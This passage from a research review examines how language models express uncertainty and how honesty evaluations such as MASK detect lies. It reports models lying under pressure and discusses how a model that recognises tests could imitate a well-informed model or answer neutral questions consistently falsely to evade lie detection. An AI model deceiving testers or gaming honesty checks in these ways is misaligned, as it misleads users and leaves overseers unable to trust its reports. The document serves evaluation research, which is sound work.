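The researchers then tested whether interval widths could predict wrong answers. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and the unambiguous questions from two open-ended sets, MAQA and AmbigQA. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the percentage chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. The "top four" method prompts the model for four answers with probabilities but uses only the first answer's probability.

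| Model and questions | Plain probability | Top four | Interval width | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 85.9 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 77.6 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 68.9 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 66.9 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 |

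For GPT-5, the stated interval improved on the plain probability by 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, well within the variation between repetitions, and the interval did slightly worse on AmbigQA. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain was 5.3 points on MMLU-Pro and a little over 4 points on each of the other two sets. The top-four method achieved more than half of that MMLU-Pro gain without asking for an interval, so considering several answers may account for much of the improvement.

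Even a large gain would not show that the widths measure second-order uncertainty. An interval centred on 95% can't be more than 10 points wide, while one centred on 50% can run from 0 to 100%, so width can predict mistakes because it reflects the credence. If a model's curves met Hoarau's standard of calibration, their spread would add no information about correctness beyond the mean. A width that predicts mistakes better than a plain probability may just be a better measure of credence. Comparing the width with the midpoint of the same interval would help to show whether the width adds anything.

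Another of their tests comes closer to the right target. It compares the model's answer probabilities with an estimate of how often each answer should occur, based on how often questions and answers appear together in a large body of text. The stated widths tracked the distance between the two better than the plain probabilities did. A well-calibrated model's probabilities should be further off, on average, when they are less settled. But frequencies in text are only a rough guide to the right probabilities, and a model's probabilities can be quite settled while being far from them.

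The betting prices were the best of the tested methods at their own task, detecting ambiguous questions. Their entropy put pairs of MAQA questions in the same order as the text-based estimate of ambiguity 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the entropy of the model's predictions. However, the prompt included an instruction to consider different interpretations, so the improvement may have come from that instruction and not from the bets.

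### Do models choose answers by maximin?

Yang and colleagues also compared the answers chosen on AmbigQA with those that several decision rules would choose. The best match was maximin, which here means choosing the answer with the highest lower probability. It matched more closely than choosing the answer with the highest upper probability, the highest single probability, or the highest average probability over clarified versions of the question.

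This is weak evidence that the model follows maximin, because the answer with the highest lower probability will often also have the highest midpoint. The two rules can be distinguished only when they lead to different answers. For example, if one answer has an interval from 35% to 40% and another from 30% to 60%, a model following maximin would choose the first, and a model following the midpoint rule would choose the second. The model could also settle on an answer first and then give it a high lower probability to match.

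### Intervals that researchers can check

No score based on a single outcome can reward a model for reporting the true width of its interval, and the interval prompt offers no reward at all. But researchers can check a model's interval for a quantity they already know. For example, the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious is also the probability that a randomly chosen German is extremely conscientious. Researchers who know that share can check the model's interval for it, as they could with a coin whose bias they had measured.

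Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. The models gave an estimate and a 95% interval for each. These intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%. More reasoning made the intervals wider overall but didn't significantly increase the share that contained the true value.

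Hobor and colleagues then used some of the answers to work out how much wider the intervals needed to be for each model, level of reasoning and dataset, and rescaled them to match. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. But multiplying every width by the same number can correct the average coverage even if the widths are random, so the result doesn't show that a model gave wider intervals where it knew less.

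In *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), language models gave full probability distributions for 178 statistics unlikely to appear in their training data. Estimates from OpenAI's o4-mini were more accurate than estimates from five real data points 37% of the time for job data, 51% for company finance and 74% for health. Across the models, accuracy was only weakly related to stated confidence. A stated Beta(50, 50) distribution implies as much certainty as 100 observations would give, so it would be far too narrow if the model's estimate were no more accurate than one from five observations.

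When a model's intervals contain the truth too rarely, the model may be too certain, or it may have a wider distribution that its stated intervals fail to convey. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that models' 99% intervals for rough numerical estimates contained the truth only 65% of the time on average. They suggest that models behave as if they draw from a truncated part of their distribution and neglect its tails. If so, a model should change its estimate in response to new data more than its stated interval implies, whereas a model that is simply overconfident should change it only by the small amount the interval implies.

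### What probability words mean to models

People usually express uncertainty in words, and models may not use those words as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign a number to each of eleven probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but mostly gave them higher values. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in earlier studies of people. A model that honestly uses "possible" to mean 51% can therefore mislead a reader who takes it to mean 37%.

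Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Mistral 7B was off by 27, which is worse than always answering 50.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each confidence phrase a probability based on how often answers containing it were correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" was 0.355, against 0.853 for people, and "almost certain" was 0.677, against 0.92. The GPT-4o figures measure the model's accuracy when it uses a phrase, which may differ from the probability it means by the phrase. A model could mean 85% by "very likely" and be wrong most of the time. Some estimates also look unreliable. "Likely" has a value of exactly zero, and "confident", "positive" and "sure" all have exactly 0.839, perhaps because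 the data were too sparse to distinguish them.

Most of these phrases describe a credence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, also tested words for second-order uncertainty. They gave nine models 100 probabilities drawn from a beta distribution and asked for one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how well the order of the phrases followed the true values, with a penalty for unused phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Telling the models the distribution's peak and its concentration, a + b, didn't help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words.

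But the test covered only a narrow range of uncertainty. The concentration ran from 50 to 950. It is 100 for Beta(50, 50) and 2 for the flat curve. Nine of the ten levels were therefore more concentrated than the curve for our familiar coin, and a model could reasonably call them all "somewhat certain". When the researchers scored the phrases against the curve's variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The study shows that models express fine differences in certainty poorly, but it doesn't show that they would describe our two coins the same way.

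A curve fitted to a phrase can also represent disagreement among readers rather than the speaker's uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits beta curves to the confidence that readers perceive in an answer, so a wide curve means that readers interpret the wording differently. The speaker might have a precise credence but have expressed it vaguely.

### Reporting a state or inferring a suitable width

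A model can produce an interval of sensible width without drawing on any uncertainty of its own. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model translated another person's written descriptions of beliefs about a coin into beta distributions. It gave Beta(1, 1) for an uninformative description and Beta(5, 5) for someone "quite confident" in a belief centred on one half. Given a prompt with 80 examples, a model could similarly infer how confident someone with 80 examples ought to be and choose the width to match.

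Such an inference may be reasonable, since people also judge how sure to be by considering their evidence. If the width a model infers also governs its bets and updates, it describes the model's state well enough. It is a problem when the width follows superficial features of the prompt. One could check this by repeating a single example 80 times and comparing the resulting interval with the one for 80 different examples. The repeated example should produce a much wider interval if the model responds to information, but a similar one if it responds to the length of the list.

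For facts learned in training, the superficial feature may be the subject's fame. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 questions about famous and obscure subjects, with a document that contradicted the correct answer. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and their ratings were much higher for famous subjects. For obscure subjects, ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but this prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation.

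A common control tests whether a second model can predict the first model's state as well as the first model can report it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this control to temperature. Models judged the temperature used to generate their own text no better than other models did, and no better than chance. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey calls the evidence mixed overall.

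This control works poorly for interval widths when all the evidence is in the prompt, because both models can read it. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) suggests a way to adapt it to factual questions. The study compared a model's attempts only on questions that the same number of other models had solved, so that a confidence score could not be predictive just because it tracked how hard the questions were. If interval widths still predicted a model's mistakes under this restriction, they would contain information specific to that model, though it might still be about the model's credence.

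A stronger control would put the evidence in the training data and keep the prompt the same. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents about an invented device that lights up red or blue when pressed. One copy's documents would report 4 presses and the other's 400, with half the presses producing red in each case. Both sets would mention the device equally often to keep familiarity the same. The researchers would then ask each copy for the probability of red and a 95% interval for the device's long-run share of red.

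Both copies should answer 50%. If they started from a flat curve and learned everything in the documents, the copy trained on documents about 4 presses should give an interval of about 15% to 85%, and the other about 45% to 55%. Since the prompts are identical, a difference in width would have to come from what the copies had learned.

In a fresh conversation, the researchers would show each copy one more red press. The copy with less evidence should move to about 57%, and the other should barely move. If only the updates differed in this way, the copies would have different second-order uncertainty that their stated intervals didn't reflect. If only the intervals differed, the copies might have learned how much evidence there was without using it to revise their credences.

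## What honesty evaluations can conclude

When a model's stated certainty doesn't match its bets or its updates, it may be lying or it may be a poor judge of its own uncertainty. Honesty evaluations are meant to distinguish lies from mistakes by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead.

### How MASK detects a lie

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a widely used evaluation of this kind. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants someone to accept as true.

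Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the model's answer about the proposition. A second language model records the answer the first model commits to in each reply, and a program compares these answers.

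An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer, and as evasion if the model avoids committing itself. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the researchers record that the model has no belief, so nothing it says under pressure can count as a lie. The honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Grok 2 on 63.0%. GPT-4o's rate rose to 63.0% when they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted every example on which it lied at least once. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its previous answer was true. Its replies matched the evaluation's verdict of lie or honest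 answer 83.6% of the time.

Some newer models do much better. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, is 96.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking scores 95.3%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for the coding model it assesses. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about seven newer models, reports that most still fit the old pattern of lower honesty with more computation, but two are far more honest than that pattern predicts.

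Developers have also used MASK to decide what to release. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, xAI's policy was to deploy a model only if it was dishonest on less than half of MASK. The company nevertheless released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, arguing that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant.

### What the test takes for granted

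The rule for unstable answers prevents models from being wrongly counted as lying, but it also improves the scores of models that know less. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate in the original study, at 13.1%. It answered honestly on only 13.9% of examples and was evasive or had no belief on the rest. Of the examples where it either lied or answered honestly, it lied on about 49%, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the honesty score. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between score and computation weakened but did not disappear.

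MASK treats belief as all or nothing, so its result depends on how a model turns a credence into an answer. Suppose two models each have a credence of 55% that the poverty rate was above 5%. One always gives the answer it finds more probable, so it says yes every time and passes the consistency checks. The other says yes 55% of the time. If its five answers are independent, they all agree only about 7% of the time, so it will usually be classed as having no belief, and MASK then can't classify it as lying.

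The first model can also overstate its certainty without penalty. If it says under pressure that the rate was "without any doubt" above 5%, MASK maps both its statement and its belief to yes and counts the example as honest. MASK can detect a change of answer, but not a change in confidence from 55% to 100%.

Ren and colleagues don't test separately whether a model intends to mislead, because the scenarios are supposed to supply that intent. In one debatable case, a model continues a user's draft saying that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. Jev, the lie detector in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), treats continuing the claim as asserting it, but the reference judge decided that the model had not committed itself. Cases of this kind made up 11 of 13 false alarms in one part of that study. Ren and colleagues also assume that the model believes the relevant fact when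 it appears in the prompt, as it does in more than a quarter of MASK's public examples.

MASK also leaves out deception by omission. The announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* classes such omission as evasion, although it can mislead a user just as a false statement can. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a later benchmark, Liar's Bench, covers strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. Neither description mentions false claims about how settled a probability is.

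### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a user asks how likely a battery from a new production line is to pass a stress test, and a model answers 70%. At least three things could be wrong with its reply:

- **A mistaken credence.** The model's credence is 70%, but its evidence supports only 40%. It has reasoned badly and reported the result in good faith.
- **A misstated credence.** The model's credence is 40%, but it says 70%.
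- **Misstated second-order uncertainty.** The model's credence is 70%, but it adds "and I am sure of that figure" when the figure is a guess.

Outcomes can't distinguish the first two models. If 40% of such batteries pass, both are equally miscalibrated. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to find out which number guides each model's choices. Yamin and colleagues' tests can show that a report leaves out information the model acts on, but a model that exaggerates by a fixed rule can pass them.

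Instructions with explicit thresholds can reveal that a model consistently exaggerates its confidence. If the user says to ship only batteries with at least a 50% chance of passing, a model with a credence of 40% should hold the battery back, even if it has told the user 70%. This assumes that the model applies the threshold it was given, as GPT-5.6 Terra nearly did in the study by Smolin and Wilder, and that it has no stake in whether the battery passes.

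Even a clear mismatch is not necessarily a lie, because a model may fail to express what it has computed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated during games with estimates read from their internal activity, and the internal estimates were more accurate.

### "70%, and I am sure of that figure"

The third failure is the hardest to detect. "Sure" needs a definite object, so here it means sure of the share of this line's batteries that would pass. Suppose the model is guessing, and its second-order distribution over that share is Beta(1.4, 0.6), which has a mean of 0.7 but the weight of only two tests. A well-informed model with Beta(70, 30) would have the same credence, with the weight of 100 tests.

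| Test | Guess | Well-informed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price of $1 if one battery passes | 70 cents | 70 cents |
| Probability that two batteries both pass | 56% | 49.2% |
| Credence after seeing one pass | 80% | 70.3% |
| Credence after seeing one failure | 46.7% | 69.3% |
| Value of seeing one test before deciding whether to buy a 70-cent ticket on the next | 7 cents | 0.2 cents |

As with the coins, no bet or scored forecast on one battery would reveal the guess if the model maximizes expected utility. Good calibration across many production lines would not rule out guessing either.

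MASK would not expose it either. The model would say under neutral questioning, as it did under pressure, that the battery will probably pass. An evaluator could also ask neutrally how sure the model is, but a model that overstates its certainty in both conversations would still give consistent answers.

The tests in the other four rows of the table could expose the guess, under the same assumptions as for the coins. Depending on the test, the model has to treat the batteries as sharing an unknown pass rate, update by Bayes' rule, or choose according to the stated payoffs. A preference for a known 70% chance over the battery would be another sign, if the model also avoids betting on the battery's failure.

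Suppose the evaluator finds that the model gives two passes a probability of 56%, and that its probability for the next pass moves to 80% after it sees one. Its claim to be sure then conflicts with the rest of its behaviour. It might still be using "sure" loosely, since even GPT-5.4 was poor at choosing phrases to express how certain it was. Or it might have no access to the state that drives its updates.

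MASK's comparison of pressured and neutral answers could help here, using behaviour instead of the neutral question. The evidence about the batteries would be the same in two sets of conversations, but in one the user would say that a rough guess is fine, and in the other that a client will sign only if the figure is firm. If the model claimed to be sure only when the client needed a firm figure, while its probability for two passes stayed at 56%, the incentive would be changing its claim. Loose wording or poor self-knowledge should affect both sets about equally.

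### Training models to express uncertainty

Developers can try to train models to avoid such misstatements. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers to each question from a model. They define the model's confidence in an answer as the share of sampled answers that do not contradict it. They then rewrite each answer to include a phrase that matches this confidence, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, and train the model on the rewritten answers.

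A score of 1 means the phrases matched the model's confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means there was no relation. On one set of factual questions, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

This improves how the model describes the variation in its answers, but that variation may not match its credence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will learn to call it certain. The phrases also form a single scale from impossible to certain, with no separate word for how settled a probability is. If the guessing model and the well-informed model each predicted a pass in 70% of samples, both would learn to say "likely".

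Developers could instead use a proper scoring rule to reward the model's stated probabilities once the outcomes are known. This should improve calibration, but it won't necessarily make the reports sincere, because training can correct the probability the model states without changing its credence.

Rewards on single outcomes have a more basic problem with claims such as "I am sure of that figure". Suppose a developer gives a model one point for adding those words if the battery passes, and takes away two if it fails. A model with a credence of 70% expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points by adding them, whether or not its figure is a guess. Both kinds of model will therefore learn to claim that they are sure, and the phrase will come to mean only that their credence is above two thirds. Changing the points would move this threshold but would not distinguish the two kinds.

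Rewards based on two batteries from the same line can do better because they give a model an incentive to report its variance honestly. The developer could first train the model to forecast results for pairs of batteries, then train it to say "sure" only when its probability that both will pass is close to the square of its credence that a single battery will pass. "Sure" would then be as reliable as the model's pair forecasts.

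### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that the model isn't choosing its answers to influence the tester. A guessing model trying to look well informed could work out how a well-informed model would behave and do the same. It would give two passes a probability of 49.2%, raise that to 70.3% after one pass, and offer almost nothing to see a test. Its answers would then match the last column of the table, and the two models would be observationally equivalent. Likewise, the bets, hedges and scored reports discussed earlier identify an agent's beliefs only if it prefers the rewards on offer to misleading the tester.

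Incentives may be too weak to prevent this. If the guessing model reports 49.2% for two passes when it believes 56%, its expected Brier penalty rises by less than 0.005. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, raise the more general concern that a language model can't receive the payment it is promised and might not care about money if it could.

A model could also exploit MASK's scoring. If it recognised the neutral questions and gave the same false answer to them as under pressure, MASK would score it as honest but inaccurate. If it answered them inconsistently, MASK would score it as having no belief. A model that did either on every example with neutral questions would never be scored as lying on those examples. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names and unrealistic details so that the pressure prompts would not look like tests, but the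 comparison also depends on the model answering the neutral questions sincerely.

One response is to measure the same thing in many settings that don't look like tests. For example, a model that manages purchasing might have to decide whether to pay for a trial batch before ordering 10,000 batteries. If it always acts as though its guesses were well founded, it will skip trials it needs, and its orders will turn out badly more often than a well-informed model's. Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. The model therefore can't keep track of what it has told other testers, although it could follow the same rule for deception every time.

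Averages may hide occasional lapses. Suppose the guessing model recognises 360 of 400 test settings and imitates a well-informed model in those. It will give two passes a probability of 49.2% in those settings and 56% in the other 40. Its average, 49.9%, is close to the well-informed model's 49.2%. The tester should look for a cluster of answers near 56% and check whether they come from the settings that least resemble tests.

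The other response is to look for evidence inside the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that altering the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. This shows that researchers can change how often a model lies by intervening on its internal activity, but part of the gain may come from the model evading more questions. In the original MASK study, the same model avoided lying on 55.1% of examples but gave an honest answer on only 24.7%, so the 53.6% score probably includes evasive replies.

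Reading a belief from internal activity is harder. Researchers usually train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one such method's accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences were negated, as in "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in its training data but not in the negated sentences.

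They therefore propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across related sentences, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to write. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested probes against these requirements. In large models, the probes distinguished truth from falsehood well, and altering internal activity along the directions they found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on training the probes on varied data.

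These results support the idea that models represent whether a statement is true, but a probe for truth would not necessarily reveal that the battery figure is a guess. At best, it would give 70% for both the guessing model and the well-informed one. Researchers would need a probe for the amount of evidence behind a figure. They could train it on copies of a model, some of which had learned from 4 records of a device and others from 400 records of the same device, and then apply it while a model claims to be sure. They would still need to test the probe on models that have a reason to hide what they know.

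### Is there a hidden fact?

Calling a model dishonest assumes that there is a fact about what it believes. Interpretationists say that such facts depend on what best explains behaviour. In the version that Smolin and Wilder quote from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, the fact that one hidden number accurately predicts capable models' answers is direct evidence that they have credences.

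Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal representation of truth, for practical reasons. When they wrote, it was unclear whether language models had preferences, and the models' behaviour was limited, whereas researchers could inspect and alter every internal state. The first two reasons are weaker now that the strongest models' decisions fit together well. Goldstein and Levinstein use both kinds of evidence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which examines internal representations and dispositions to act.

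The two views can lead to different verdicts when the same behaviour fits more than one state. Two of the agents discussed earlier made identical choices in every bet on one coin toss. One had a probability interval from 30% to 70% and a moderate dislike of ambiguity, while the other had an interval from 40% to 60% and a stronger dislike. Suppose a model makes those choices and says that its probability is "somewhere between 40% and 60%". An evaluator might suspect that its real interval is wider.

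For an interpretationist, if no possible behaviour favours one interval over the other, no fact makes the statement false, so there is nothing to be dishonest about. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) calls this problem indeterminacy and argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may explain an AI agent's behaviour equally well, so interpretationists must add strict constraints or give up their view. But the two agents would bet differently on the coin's bias, so here an interpretationist should ask for more evidence before dismissing the charge of dishonesty.

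The model's statement is also part of the behaviour to explain. The narrower interval explains both its bets and its words if the model is sincere, whereas the wider interval explains them only if the model also had a reason to understate its uncertainty. Without evidence of such a reason, interpretationism favours the reading on which the model is sincere, so it matters whether the model's claims change under pressure.

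Someone who looks for internal states can say that the charge is unproven but may still be true. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, though, a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a similar method, in which researchers check whether a candidate internal state performs the functions of a belief. A representation of the wider interval would therefore have to affect some of the model's outputs, even if not its bets on one toss.

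The disagreement is sharpest over a model that guesses but would behave like a well-informed one in every possible setting. Assuming that it is well informed would correctly predict everything it did, so an interpretationist would have no grounds for calling it dishonest. But its internal activity might contain a record of how little evidence it had, and it might use that record to work out what to conceal. If researchers found this, Herrmann and Levinstein's approach would support calling the model dishonest, even though no behavioural test could show that it was.
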